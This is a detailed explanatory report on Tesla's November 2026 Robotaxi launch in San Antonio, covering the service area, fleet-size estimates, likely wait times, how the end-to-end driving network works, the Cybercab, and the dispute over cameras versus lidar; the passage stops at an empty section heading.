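# Tesla's robotaxi service in San Antonio, Texas

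## The launch of 9 November 2026 and how Tesla got there

Tesla began selling rides in San Antonio through Robotaxi, its ride-hailing service that uses self-driving cars, on Monday 9 November 2026. It opened the service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 and has since expanded it to other cities in Texas and Florida. Tesla also runs a version with human drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had already started driverless rides in San Antonio in February 2026, as Axios reported in *Waymo launches driverless car service in San Antonio* (2026).

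Tesla announced the San Antonio launch on X shortly after midnight and promised rides that same day, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Tesla officially rolls out Robotaxi service in San Antonio* (2026). The starting time was 5 a.m. Central, according to *特斯拉Robotaxi服务拓展至圣安东尼奥，服务区域约275平方英里* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, and *Tesla Robotaxi startet in San Antonio*, a German report by Schock (2026).

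On 28 October, twelve days before the launch, CultureMap San Antonio's *Tesla eyes San Antonio for Cybercab launch as robotaxi race heats up* (2026) reported another post on X, in which Tesla named four new markets: San Antonio, Las Vegas, Phoenix and Jacksonville, Florida. The post was the first public sign of an autumn launch, though Tesla had mentioned San Antonio as a future market more than a year earlier.

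### The basic terms

A robotaxi is any car that carries paying passengers while software drives. Tesla also calls its own service Robotaxi. Most of the dispute over that service concerns the people who may back up the software. A safety monitor, called a "safety operator" in some news reports, is a Tesla employee who rides in the car and can stop it or step in. A remote operator sees the car's camera feeds from a distance and can advise the car or, in some cases, drive it. Tesla used both when it started in Austin, Wccftech reported at the time.

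Tesla calls a ride "unsupervised" when no safety monitor is in the car, though remote operators may still be watching. A supervised ride has a monitor in the car to watch the driving and correct it.

Engineers use a different scale, from the standards body SAE International, which grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. The argument over Tesla is mostly about Levels 2 and 4. At Level 2 the software steers and controls the speed, but a human has to watch the road the whole time and take over the moment something goes wrong. Full Self-Driving (FSD), the software that Tesla sells to car owners, is Level 2 despite its name, because the owner must supervise it. At Level 4 the software does all of the driving, including bringing the car to a safe stop when it cannot go on, but only within limits that the company sets beforehand, such as a mapped zone or certain kinds of weather. Waymo's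 driverless cars in San Antonio are Level 4.

The two levels differ in whether a person has to watch the road, wherever that person sits. If a car needed somebody in an office to watch its cameras every second and be ready to brake, it would still be at Level 2, even with nobody in the front seats. An empty driver's seat is good evidence that a company trusts its software, but it does not by itself show that the car is above Level 2.

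Tesla and Waymo, the two companies in San Antonio, disagree on whether a Level 2 product can grow into a Level 4 one. In August 2026 Waymo called that route a "false summit", a point that looks like the top of a mountain but has higher ground behind it. The comparison suggests that a system that drives well under human supervision may still be far from driving without it. Waymo did not name Tesla, but Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, took the remark as aimed at the company.

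### What Tesla left open

Tesla gave riders a start time and a service area, which 金融界 put at about 275 square miles, but not the number of cars. Schock wrote that the fleet's size was unknown and that Robotaxi Tracker, an independent website that estimates fleets partly from riders' reports, had not yet logged any Tesla robotaxis in San Antonio that Monday morning. That shows little, because the service was only a few hours old and a site that depends on riders' reports always lags behind the first rides. But in those opening hours, the evidence that the service was working came from Tesla itself.

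It is less clear whether safety monitors were in the cars. 金融界 describes the San Antonio rides as unsupervised, and Schock counts eight cities where Tesla now reports unsupervised rides, but neither article quotes Tesla on safety monitors in San Antonio specifically. Neither article is strong evidence, because 金融界 labels its article as AI-generated from third-party data, and Schock wrote with the help of AI tools and relied on a report by Electrek, an American news site on electric vehicles.

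Tesla's practice elsewhere in Texas provides better evidence. When the company opened in Fort Worth a week earlier, *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that the cars there carried no safety monitor, as in Tesla's other Texas cities. On 19 November, Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* listed San Antonio among Tesla's service areas but noted only for the Bay Area that drivers supervise the cars, which it attributed to California's rules. San Antonio's cars therefore probably also run without monitors. This is an inference, and Tesla could put monitors in some cars for a few weeks in a new city without announcing it. The inference also doesn't cover remote operators.

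Confirmation that the service existed came over the following hours and days. On Monday morning Schock had not found a second independent source for the launch. By that afternoon in Texas, two local outlets had covered it. CultureMap San Antonio cited Tesla's post, and in the San Antonio Current, Karlis (2026) reported in *Tesla Robotaxi begins San Antonio service* that the city now had another self-driving ride service. Ten days later Kothari listed San Antonio among the cities Tesla was serving.

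According to Kothari's article, riders in San Antonio on 19 November got a Model Y, the sport utility vehicle that Tesla also sells to the public. Tesla then had Cybercabs, its two-seat robotaxis without steering wheel or pedals, only in Austin and Dallas. The October headline in CultureMap San Antonio had referred to a launch with the Cybercab, and Karlis's report included a picture of a Cybercab at a car show.

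### From one city to eight

Tesla carried its first paying robotaxi passengers in Austin in June 2025. According to S&P Global's *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors*, selected customers got early access to a new app and could hail a Model Y, with a safety monitor on board, for a flat fare of $4.20. The service zone covered about 20 square miles. Tesla enlarged it in stages over the following months and also opened a Bay Area service, but it did not enter a third market in 2025.

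Safety monitors stayed in the front seats of Tesla's robotaxis in Austin for seven months. On 22 January 2026, Tesla began offering rides without them in what its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, called "a few" of the cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026).

On 18 April 2026 Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Dallas and Houston. Electrek's *Tesla launches ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston and Dallas with tiny geofences* (2026) called this the first expansion beyond Austin and San Francisco. The Houston zone covered about 25 square miles. Axios's *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* (2026) placed it nearly 14 miles northwest of downtown, around Jersey Village and Willowbrook, and noted that Houston's other self-driving services had not started in the suburbs.

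In June Tesla announced unsupervised cars across the whole Austin metropolitan area, as RTTNews reported in *Tesla Launches Robotaxi Service In Austin*. As late as 20 August, Bonk (2026) said in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* only that this appeared to be happening. A few cars in Austin had given unsupervised rides in January, long before the whole fleet was unsupervised, so when Tesla calls a new city unsupervised on its first day, the description may apply to only some of the cars there.

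Tesla expanded to Florida next, opening in Orlando and Tampa in late July, according to IT之家. Miami's opening date is less certain, but it was probably earlier, since a Reuters report of 23 July, published by BNN Bloomberg as *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026), already listed Florida among the places Tesla had reached.

On 3 September Tesla put the Cybercab into service in Austin. The app now sends either a Cybercab or a Model Y, depending on which is available and how many people are travelling, according to Xinhua's *Tesla launches driverless Cybercab service in U.S. Austin* (2026). Tesla did not say when it would introduce the car elsewhere. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, said the same day that it was in contact with the company and evaluating the situation.

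Tesla then opened service in two cities in eight days. Fort Worth started on 2 November with a zone of roughly 145 square miles that included all or parts of suburbs such as Benbrook and Saginaw, as CultureMap Fort Worth reported in *Driverless Tesla Robotaxis are now cruising on Fort Worth streets* (2026). It was Tesla's first new city in about three months and had not been among the four markets the company named in October. San Antonio followed on 9 November. Tesla had started with a small zone in Austin and Houston, but its zone in San Antonio was as large on the first morning as the one it had taken more than a year to build up in Austin.

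Schock called San Antonio the service's eighth city, which is correct if California is excluded. The eight are Austin, Dallas, Houston, Fort Worth and San Antonio in Texas, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida. Kothari gives the same list, and IT之家 had named the other seven a week earlier, with Fort Worth as the seventh. On 3 November, six days before the San Antonio launch, *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务已在美国8个城市运营* (2026), a brief item from the Chinese news outlet 界面新闻, already put the service in eight cities across Texas, Florida and California. The extra city must be the Bay Area, where a human driver supervises the car, and including it makes San Antonio the ninth.

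### What Musk had forecast

When Tesla's Austin service opened, Time Out (2025) reported that the company planned to expand to San Francisco, Los Angeles and San Antonio. The San Antonio service opened more than sixteen months later, and the plan has gone better there than in the other two cities. San Francisco got a service with drivers, and Los Angeles was not on Kothari's list in November 2026. The obstacle in California is partly legal. Tesla has no permit there to operate a robotaxi service, or even to test cars without a safety driver in the front seat, according to a Reuters report carried by GDN Online.

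Musk's national forecasts went much further. In July 2025, according to the same report, he said that the network would grow at a "hyper-exponential rate" and would be available to half the United States population by the end of that year. At the end of the year, Tesla was carrying passengers in two metropolitan areas, Austin and the Bay Area, and still had its own staff in the front seats in both. The San Antonio zone, the largest Tesla has launched with in any city, has about a million residents by Robotaxi Tracker's estimate. Half the country is about 170 million people, so Tesla would have needed around 170 zones of that population within six months.

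Forecasts of the fleet's size have so far been no more accurate. In June 2025 Fortune (2025) wrote that reaching a million cars might take a year or more, which was cautious compared with Musk's promises. Time Out called the growth forecast for the end of 2026 a staggering leap, given that Waymo had needed over a decade to build a fleet of 1,500. In November 2026 Robotaxi Tracker put Tesla's fleet across all its cities at 666 cars. Musk has since spoken of two million Cybercabs in the United States, without a firm date, and Kothari advised readers to be sceptical of that figure given Tesla's record.

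In 2026 Musk and other Tesla executives began saying that they are expanding carefully to avoid injuries and deaths, GDN Online reports. A serious crash with nobody at the wheel could end the company's service in a whole state, and a firm that believed this would expand slowly even with good software. But passengers' experience suggests that caution is not the only cause. In June 2026 Insurance Journal's *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* compared the high hopes of Musk's July 2025 earnings call with the service riders were getting a year later, and Reuters reporters found gaps in the service when they tried it. Caution about crashes can explain the long waits, because it leads a company to put few cars on the road, but it less easily explains rides that stall once they are under way.

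The promise in the October post was narrower, covering only San Antonio, Las Vegas, Phoenix and Jacksonville rather than the whole country. Tesla launched in San Antonio within twelve days of the post, but the other three cities were still missing from Kothari's list on 19 November.

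## Service area and number of cars

### The launch map

On Tesla's map, the San Antonio service area runs from Loop 1604, the outer of the city's two ring roads, in the north to just south of downtown. It includes the centre and much of the northern suburbs but leaves out most of the south side. Robotaxi Tracker put the area at about 274 square miles, according to Schock, and 金融界 gave 275. That is a little more than half the size of the city of San Antonio, which covers roughly 500 square miles.

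Schock writes that the zone's roughly one million residents make up 51% of the metropolitan region. That would give the region about two million people, which is closer to the population of Bexar County, the county around San Antonio, than to that of the official metropolitan area. The 2020 census counted about 2.6 million people in the metropolitan area, so the zone holds about two-fifths of them.

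San Antonio International Airport lies inside Tesla's service area boundary, but Tesla reportedly does not serve it. Waymo has served the airport since 14 October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Leaving the airport out hardly changes the population figure, but it matters a good deal to visitors, whose first and last trips in a city often start or end there.

### How Robotaxi Tracker gets its figures

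Ethan McKanna, an engineering student at Texas A&M University, built Robotaxi Tracker because Tesla would not say how many cars it ran. He told Electrek (2025) that he began by reverse-engineering the Robotaxi app. The app can fetch an estimated wait time from Tesla before anyone books a ride. Briefly's *The Number of Robotaxis Tesla Is Actually Running Will Make You Snort* quotes him as saying that every five minutes his server requested a wait time at about ten points in the two areas Tesla then served, and stored the answer. He counted the service as available if the app gave a wait time, but not if it returned an error or a notice of high demand.

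In December 2025 his data showed 32 different Model Ys in Austin, and Futurism's *Small Time* reported that fewer than ten seemed to be giving rides at the same time. Two months earlier, Musk had forecast 500 or more cars in the Austin area by the end of the year, according to Insurance Journal.

The site now relies heavily on the public. According to Robotaxi Tracker's *Methodology*, it combines users' submissions with automated collection and statistical modelling. People who see a robotaxi can sign in and submit its licence plate. According to Robotaxi Tracker's *Live Fleet Data and Wait Times*, riders can also log their trips and report how long they waited, and the site reviews these reports before publishing them. The methodology page says the figures include only vehicles and trips that the community has found and may fall well short of the real fleet.

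A car that operates in a quiet suburb at night may go unreported for weeks. A running total can also overstate the current fleet because it includes cars that Tesla has since withdrawn. In early June 2026, Electrek (2026) used the site's data to report that Tesla's unsupervised fleet had reached a cumulative 25 cars in late April and then fallen to 20 active ones. The same article gave Austin 20 active unsupervised cars in one sentence and roughly 14 in the next, so it can be unclear which cars a number includes.

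Official data offer a rough check on the tracker's counts. New Texas rules made Tesla's fleet size public in May 2026, and in early June the company had 59 cars in three Texas cities, according to Insurance Journal. Electrek's figures from the tracker that month add up to 29 active cars: 20 in Austin, three in Dallas and six in Houston. Some of the other 30 were probably cars that nobody had reported, and others may have been parked in a depot. The two totals don't show how many cars were in each group, but they suggest that the tracker is right about the order of magnitude and may miss up to half of the cars.

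McKanna also worked at Tesla in the summer of 2026. The job gave him inside knowledge of the programme but also tied him to the company whose cars he counts. He has still criticised Tesla's maps in public.

### Where the app accepts trips

Tesla's app accepts pickups and drop-offs only in part of the displayed service area, the bookable area. Riders could reasonably conclude that any address in the service area is allowed, because Tesla's website tells them to enter a destination within it and then check the fare and wait time.

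In October 2026, McKanna found that Tesla did not serve all of its published zone in Houston. Tesla had just extended the zone from the north-western suburbs to downtown and Bellaire, in the shape of a rocket. *Tesla's rocket-shaped Robotaxi map in Houston is partly 'fake'* (Lambert, 2026) reports that when McKanna placed a pickup pin downtown, well inside the published outline, the app showed the location as unavailable. For another trip, the app estimated about 40 minutes in the car to travel two blocks. McKanna said that self-driving companies often advertise zones that they do not serve in full, but he called Houston's the most egregious case he had seen.

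One rider's attempts cannot show how much of a zone is closed. Koby Pierce, a Tesla enthusiast, tested four Texas cities more systematically, using an emulator (a program that imitates a phone on a computer) to check where the app would accept a pickup and a drop-off. The website Not a Tesla App published his results on 5 November, four days before the San Antonio launch, and Schock summarised them. Pierce found that riders could book in 160 of 273 square miles in Austin, or 59%. The share was 73% in Fort Worth, 74% in Houston and 78% in Dallas. The places where riders could not book were often airports, railway crossings, parks and thinly populated land.

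Much of the land where the app doesn't accept trips is empty, so Tesla excludes a smaller share of residents than of the advertised area. In Austin, 83% of the people in the advertised zone live in the 160 square miles where the app accepts trips. That area is about three and a half times as densely populated as the 113 square miles that Tesla leaves out.

The service area includes the homes of 83% of residents, but the share of trips it covers may differ because a trip must start and end at bookable places. If people travelled only between homes chosen at random, about 69% of trips (0.83 × 0.83) would be bookable. Real trips also go to workplaces, shops, parks and airports, so the true share could be higher or lower, depending mostly on whether the places Tesla leaves out are popular destinations.

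This may also explain why McKanna singled out Houston, although Pierce found a larger gap in Austin. Closing a few downtown blocks removes little area but many destinations. The two men also tested on different days, and Tesla may have changed the bookable area in between.

Pierce's emulator method shows what the app accepts, but not whether a car then comes. The results also go out of date quickly. On 2 December, Kothari reported in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla was extending the Austin zone to the northern suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park, so the 273 square miles that Pierce tested no longer match the service area there.

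When the service opened, nobody had tested how much of San Antonio's 274-square-mile zone was bookable. If the share falls within the range of the other four cities, 59% to 78%, riders can use between 162 and 214 square miles. Electrek estimated nearly the same range, 160 to 210. Austin's zone is almost the same size as San Antonio's and has the lowest bookable share of the four. If large zones generally include more parkland and thinly settled edges, San Antonio's share would be near the bottom of the range, but four cities are too few to establish a pattern.

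### Registered, deployed and active cars

Published figures for Tesla's Texas fleet in September 2026 range from eight cars to 476 because sources count different things. Some count registered cars, which Tesla has entered on the state's list of automated vehicles, as Texas now requires. Others count deployed cars, which the company has sent to a city for the service, or active cars, which people have seen carrying riders within a given period, usually the past seven or 30 days.

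The list is the only official source among these. Platform Aeronaut's *Data notes*, which documents a website that archives the list, says it contains each car's identification number, model year, make and model. These details don't show where a car operates or whether it is in service at all. *Data notes* also warns readers not to treat the date the website first records a car on the list as the date the car was deployed.

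On the evening of 2 September, the day before the Cybercab entered service, Tesla had 420 cars on the list, 45 of them Cybercabs, according to Xinhua. By 22 September the total was 476, made up of 409 Model Ys and 67 Cybercabs. *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles* (Lambert, 2026) compares that total with the tracker's sightings. People had seen 265 of the 476 cars on the road at some point, 179 of them in the previous 30 days. In the previous seven days, they had reported only eight cars carrying passengers in Austin.

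The eight cars were counted in one city over one week, whereas the list of 476 covers all of Texas, so dividing eight by 476 would exaggerate how idle the fleet was. The number of people reporting rides had also changed. Tesla had invited supporters and influencers to Austin for the Cybercab's launch on 3 September. In the days after the launch, before these visitors went home, the number of cars seen carrying riders rose past 100, from between 20 and 40 for most of the year.

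Lambert took the fall to eight as a sign that the fleet had not grown since June 2025, when Tesla started with about the same number of cars. That is possible, and Tesla could easily have added cars for the event and then removed them. But the count would also fall if fewer people filmed and logged their rides, even if every car kept working, so it is safest to treat eight as a minimum.

Tesla's Houston fleet appears to have grown. Axios, citing the tracker, reported two cars there on the opening weekend in April, and Electrek reported six in early June. In *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*, Lambert (2026) reported that the tracker had 34 driverless Model Ys for the enlarged zone by 26 October, and mocked the number as tiny for such an area. That number is seventeen times the April count, though part of the increase may come from more people looking for the cars.

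Registrations jumped again in November. By the end of the month, Texas listed 1,107 Cybercabs, and riders had logged 518 of them, according to *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026). Tesla maintains its own entries on the list and added 285 Cybercabs, more than a quarter of the total, on Thanksgiving, 26 November. The batch is a sign of how fast Tesla is building and registering cars, but it is very unlikely that all 285 began carrying passengers that day.

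Few if any of those Cybercabs operate in San Antonio, since the model was still running only in Austin and Dallas on 2 December, according to Kothari. The latest published count of Tesla robotaxis in San Antonio is the tracker's zero from the launch morning, which is certainly too low by now. Houston's 34 cars are the closest guide to the real number, but only a rough one, because Tesla had been in Houston for six months by then.

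### Cars per square mile and waiting time

Riders wait longer when the zone is large and has few cars. A rider waits for a car to become free and then for it to drive to the pickup point. If Tesla's free cars are scattered randomly across the zone, the average straight-line distance from a rider to the nearest one is half the square root of the area per free car. On a grid of streets, the drive is about a quarter longer than that.

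A hypothetical San Antonio fleet of 30 cars, slightly fewer than Houston had in October, would have one car per 6.3 square miles if the bookable area were 190 square miles, near the middle of the range above. If all 30 cars were free, the nearest would be about 1.3 miles away in a straight line and 1.6 miles by road. At an average of 20 miles per hour, it would arrive in about five minutes.

In a popular service, most cars are busy. If 25 of the 30 cars are carrying or collecting other riders, each of the five free cars has to cover 38 square miles, and the average drive to the pickup rises to nearly four miles, or 12 minutes. If only one car is free, the average drive takes about 26 minutes. Charging and cleaning also take cars out of service for part of the day.

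Because the distance varies with the square root of the area per free car, Tesla would need four times as many free cars to halve it. Doubling the zone without adding cars would lengthen the average drive to a pickup by about 41%. Cars would then spend more time driving without a paying passenger, leaving fewer free for new requests. Detours also reduce the number of free cars. One early Cybercab ride in Austin took 70 minutes instead of ten, Lambert wrote in his September article, so the car was unavailable to other riders for an extra hour.

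The number of cars also limits the number of rides. If each ride occupies a car for half an hour, including the drive to the pickup, 30 cars can complete at most 60 rides an hour, or about one for every 17,000 of the zone's roughly one million residents. When people request more than 60 rides in an hour, some have to wait or go without.

Tesla's earlier launches show roughly how densely it has been willing to deploy cars at the start. The table uses figures Axios took from Robotaxi Tracker in April 2026, along with the hypothetical San Antonio fleet.

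| City | Cars | Square miles | Square miles per car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston, April 2026 | 2 | 24 | 12 |
| Austin, April 2026, all cars | more than 40 | 244 | about 6 |
| Austin, April 2026, fully driverless cars only | about 12 | 244 | about 20 |
| San Antonio, hypothetical | 30 | 190 | 6.3 |

The April figures use the advertised zones, while the San Antonio row uses an estimate of the bookable area. Over San Antonio's full 274-square-mile zone, the hypothetical fleet would have one car per 9.1 square miles, somewhat denser than Houston's fleet at its launch and less dense than Austin's that month. The long waits that Insurance Journal reported date from June, when Tesla had 59 cars for all of Texas.

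No measured wait times for San Antonio seem to be public yet. Riders can report theirs to Robotaxi Tracker, but an average of these reports would make the service look better than it is, because people who gave up or were never offered a car have no wait to report. McKanna's 2025 method avoids part of this problem because it also includes the times when the app offered no car. Using it at fixed points in San Antonio, at all hours, would show how long riders wait and how often they can get a ride.

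## How the cars drive themselves

### A ride in a Model Y

Suppose somebody in downtown San Antonio wants to go to a house in the northern suburbs. The rider enters the address in the Robotaxi app and accepts the fare and estimated wait. Tesla's system then assigns a Model Y, which was still the only model in San Antonio in early December 2026. The car has probably been waiting at a charger or in a car park, where robotaxis stay between rides, according to Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), a manual for police officers and fire crews in Texas.

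The car drives to the pickup point empty, using the same software as during the ride, then shifts into Park and flashes its hazard lights. The rider checks the licence plate against the app, gets in, fastens the seat belt and taps Start Ride. Tesla may cancel if the rider doesn't turn up within seven minutes, according to its website.

The navigation system supplies a route, which determines where the car should turn. The driving software decides how to follow that route, including whether a gap in traffic is big enough for a lane change and how much room to leave beside a parked truck. It bases these decisions on video from the car's cameras and carries them out by steering, accelerating and braking.

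The car uses cameras and sound detection to pick up flashing lights and sirens, and it should slow down, yield or pull over for an emergency vehicle. If its data connection or some of its hardware fails, it flashes its hazard lights at double speed and tries to reach the nearest safe stopping place. A rider who wants to get out early can tap Pull Over on the touchscreen or in the app, according to Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi*.

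At the destination, the car parks, flashes its hazard lights again and lets the rider out. It drives off by itself once the doors are closed. If a door is left open, the car stays parked because Tesla designed the software to switch off self-driving in that case.

### From video to steering

Tesla's cars now drive with a single neural network, a program that engineers train on examples instead of writing out its rules. The network takes in camera video, the route and the car's speed, and outputs a steering command and an acceleration command. Engineers call this design end-to-end. Many self-driving systems instead use separate programs to detect objects and lane lines, predict how other road users will move, and plan the car's path. Tesla used to build its software this way, and Elluswamy (2025) explained the change to computer vision researchers in *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*.

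His main argument is that programmers cannot write down what good driving is. In one of his clips, a Tesla steers into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. Cars should normally stay out of that lane, but the road ahead was visibly empty. A programmer would have to decide in advance how to weigh the puddle against the oncoming lane, and do the same for thousands of other small dilemmas.

Elluswamy also argued that separate programs lose information when they pass on their results. For example, a detector may estimate only a 60% chance that a shape is a pedestrian. If it reports just yes or no, the planning program cannot account for the uncertainty. A single network also takes a predictable amount of time to make each decision, which matters in a moving car.

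The drawback is an enormous input. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, a conference talk from June 2026, Elluswamy roughly estimated that seven five-megapixel cameras with 30 seconds of history produce about two billion tokens, the small pieces into which a network divides its input. The network has to reduce these to two tokens, the next steering command and the next acceleration. He said the leading language models take in a million or two tokens. He called his example an illustration, not the exact configuration, and described the frame rate only as "reasonably high".

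The seven cameras together produce 35 million pixels each time they take a picture. At an assumed 30 frames a second, that is 31.5 billion pixels in 30 seconds, so each token would represent about 16 pixels, or a four-by-four patch.

While recruiting at a research conference in December 2025, Tesla cited processing a million video pixels in about one millisecond as an example of its chip engineers' work. At that speed, a computer that handled the cameras one after another would need 35 milliseconds to process one picture from each. A car at 30 miles per hour travels about a foot and a half in that time, which adds little to its stopping distance. The rest of the network's calculations may take longer.

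Elluswamy concedes that separate programs are easier to debug. Tesla therefore trains the network to produce other outputs as well as driving commands, such as the positions of vehicles, the state of traffic lights, a 3D model of the scene and explanations in words. If a car parks too close to another, engineers can check whether the network's estimate of the gap was wrong or only its steering was. These checks help engineers trace mistakes, but Elluswamy overstated their value when he told his June audience that they allow guarantees about rare situations. The network can output a correct description of a scene and still produce the wrong driving commands.

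### Training data and the simulator

Tesla trains the network on recordings from its customers' cars. The fleet produces 500 years of driving, or about 4.4 million hours, every day, according to Teslarati, a news site that follows the company. That is far more than Tesla can store, and most of it is uneventful motorway driving. Some cars save a clip when a preset trigger fires, and small networks look for particular kinds of scene. Tesla also compares what its model predicted with what then happened, and treats clips with a large difference as worth keeping.

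Elluswamy's examples suggest how the rare clips help. In 2025 he showed a car spinning out of control in front of a Tesla. The Tesla began to brake, slowing by about nine miles per hour every second, before the other car hit the barrier and bounced back towards the Tesla's lane. In June 2026 he showed an empty robotaxi swerving round cyclists who had fallen in front of it, and a passenger's video of a robotaxi in Houston waiting for children to leave a school bus. The network can handle such scenes, but Tesla chose the clips, so they don't show how often it fails.

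A known weakness of copying human drivers from recordings is that the network's small errors affect what happens next on the road but not in a recording. A car that drifts a few inches sees a slightly different scene, and its next error starts from that new position. Elluswamy warned that a network can score very well on recordings and still drive poorly.

Tesla tests its driving software, a neural network, in a simulator that is also a neural network. The simulator takes a scene and a driving command and generates the next scene as video for eight cameras at once. Engineers connect the two in a loop, so the software drives through an artificial world. They can replay an old failure, such as a car coming too close to a pedestrian at night, and see whether newer software leaves more room. They can also make a car in the next lane cut in, or let the software improve by trial and error.

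The simulator learns from the same kind of recordings as the driving network. If those recordings include few flooded creek crossings, both networks may get floods wrong, and the software could pass a simulated test that it would fail on a real road.

### The computer and the software version

The driving network runs on AI4, a computer that Tesla designed. It has two main chips with separate power supplies and data connections, and each runs a copy of the networks. The chips check each other's results, and if one fails the other can keep driving, Elluswamy said in June. While both work, Tesla also uses them together for more demanding calculations, so a car that loses a chip probably runs less capable software until it stops. A second chip doesn't help when the camera images are bad, for instance when the sun shines straight into a lens.

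Tesla gave its robotaxis new software months before its customers got it. In July 2026, Elluswamy told investors that the cars in service were running an early build of FSD version 15 with about 40% of the planned improvements, according to IT之家's *特斯拉FSD v15早期版本已上路，Robotaxi车队率先搭载* (2026). The finished version was to have ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) as the version customers had at the time.

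Owners in the United States began receiving version 15 in November. Schock (2026) reports in *FSD 15 ist da* that Musk says the robotaxis run the same version, so San Antonio's cars presumably do too. The robotaxis' hardware is nearly the same as that of owners' cars. IT之家 mentions two additions, a communications module at the rear window and a washer for the rear camera.

Tesla classes the robotaxi as Level 4, while version 15 in owners' cars is still Level 2 and needs a driver to watch the road. Tesla chooses where and in what weather its robotaxis operate, and has staff to recover a car that gets stuck. Owners may use the software in places and conditions where Tesla would not run a car without a driver. Tesla aims to let the first owners add their Model Ys to the robotaxi fleet in the second quarter of 2027, according to Mehrotra (2026), in *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its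 Robotaxi fleet*.

Tesla claims that version 15 brings a 25-fold drop in critical interventions, the moments when a driver has to prevent something dangerous. But as Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, Tesla does not give the starting figure, so it is hard to tell how much better the new version drives. An owner at the wheel would welcome an improvement from one intervention in 1,000 miles to one in 25,000, but that would not be nearly good enough for a driverless car. If the starting figure were one in 100,000 miles, the new rate would be one in 2.5 million.

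### The Cybercab

Elluswamy said in 2025 that the Cybercab uses the same neural networks. Kothari reports that Tesla plans to bring it to Miami on 10 December. The car has two seats because, by Elluswamy's estimate, at least 80% of trips carry one passenger, and a larger car wastes energy on those trips.

A Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody inside can take over the driving. A police officer can drive a stranded Model Y after showing identification to a camera on the car and getting Tesla's permission.

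According to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026), a door opens when the car detects the phone of the person who booked, and closes once the passenger has buckled up. The passenger then touches Start Ride on the screen. Children under 13 may not travel in the car.

Pressing the stop button between the two roof lights ends the ride, connects the passenger to Tesla's support staff and makes the car pull over as soon as it safely can, which may take a while on a motorway. Tesla reserves the button for emergencies and recommends Pull Over on the touchscreen when there is no immediate danger.

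To stop the car faster, the passenger has to pull the door lever all the way up. This releases the door mechanically, and the car then stops in its lane, although at high speed it may pull over instead. Tesla warns that doing this without an immediate danger can cause a crash. A light pull during the ride does not stop the car.

One good reason to limit what passengers can do is that a frightened passenger who stopped the car in a motorway lane might cause a worse crash than the one they feared. But the limit also means that a passenger can't brake if the software misses an obstacle they can see.

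### Cameras alone or cameras with lidar

Tesla's robotaxis have neither radar nor lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, use radar, lidar and cameras, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Tesla Launches Steering Wheel-Free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026).

A lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, so the reflection from a car 50 metres away returns after a third of a microsecond. Radar uses radio waves, which get through rain and fog better, and also measures how fast an object is approaching. Waymo's software uses its sensors to build a detailed 3D model of the surroundings, including pedestrians and cars that a human driver might struggle to see, according to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*. Waymo also prepares detailed maps of a city in advance.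 Tesla's network takes in maps too, but only for navigation.

A camera image contains no distances, so Tesla's network has to infer them. One clue is parallax, the way near objects shift more in the picture than distant ones as the car moves. The error in a distance estimated from parallax grows with the square of the distance, so if it is half a metre at 25 metres, it is about two metres at 50 and eight metres at 100. A lidar's error stays roughly constant. Estimates from parallax are less accurate when the car drives straight ahead, because the camera hardly moves sideways.

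In 2025, Elluswamy explained why standard methods produce distorted 3D models from a car's video. Tesla's network generates the model directly, using what it has learned about the shapes of roads and vehicles, and in his examples the result was much cleaner. This probably works best for familiar objects. The network has less relevant training to use when it encounters a trailer with a strange load, while a lidar can measure the trailer's distance without recognizing it.

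The other argument for extra sensors is redundancy. If a camera, a radar and a lidar each independently missed one object in a thousand, all three would miss the same object only once in a billion times. *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*, an IEEE Spectrum article published well before the robotaxi service began, called the chance of such a shared mistake vanishingly small. The real chance is higher than one in a billion because heavy rain weakens both lidar and cameras, and faulty software can misread good signals from all three sensors. The article also quoted the computer vision researcher Marc Pollefeys, who thought that more data alone would never turn a system that mostly works into one that almost never errs.

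Tesla defends its approach partly on cost and scale. Its driving software was in 1.3 million cars by June 2026, according to Elluswamy, and it can add a city without fitting new sensors or surveying every street. Elluswamy said that the first version for China drove well even though Tesla had not trained it on any Chinese data. Those cars had human drivers to correct them, so the example supports the claim that the software adapts to new places, but not that it can drive there unsupervised.

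Elluswamy says "the cameras have enough information already" and the hard part is extracting it, as quoted in New India Abroad's *Online fury at Tesla VP Elluswamy's need AI not sensors claim*. This is persuasive on a clear day, when a person could drive from the same pictures, but much less so in glare or thick spray, because better software cannot recover details that the camera never recorded.

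Waymo seems to accept part of Tesla's argument. A participant in an investors' forum thread, *Waymo’s co-ceo presents on AI driving*, took a Waymo slide to mean that cameras alone lead to good driver assistance sooner. This reading is second-hand, but it fits Waymo's "false summit" remark.

Tesla has shown that cameras are enough to run a commercial service. Elluswamy told investors that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without a safety monitor by July 2026. That distance is far too short to compare their rate of fatal crashes with that of human drivers, who have roughly one every 80 million miles in the United States.

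### Low sun, rain, floods, railways and roadworks

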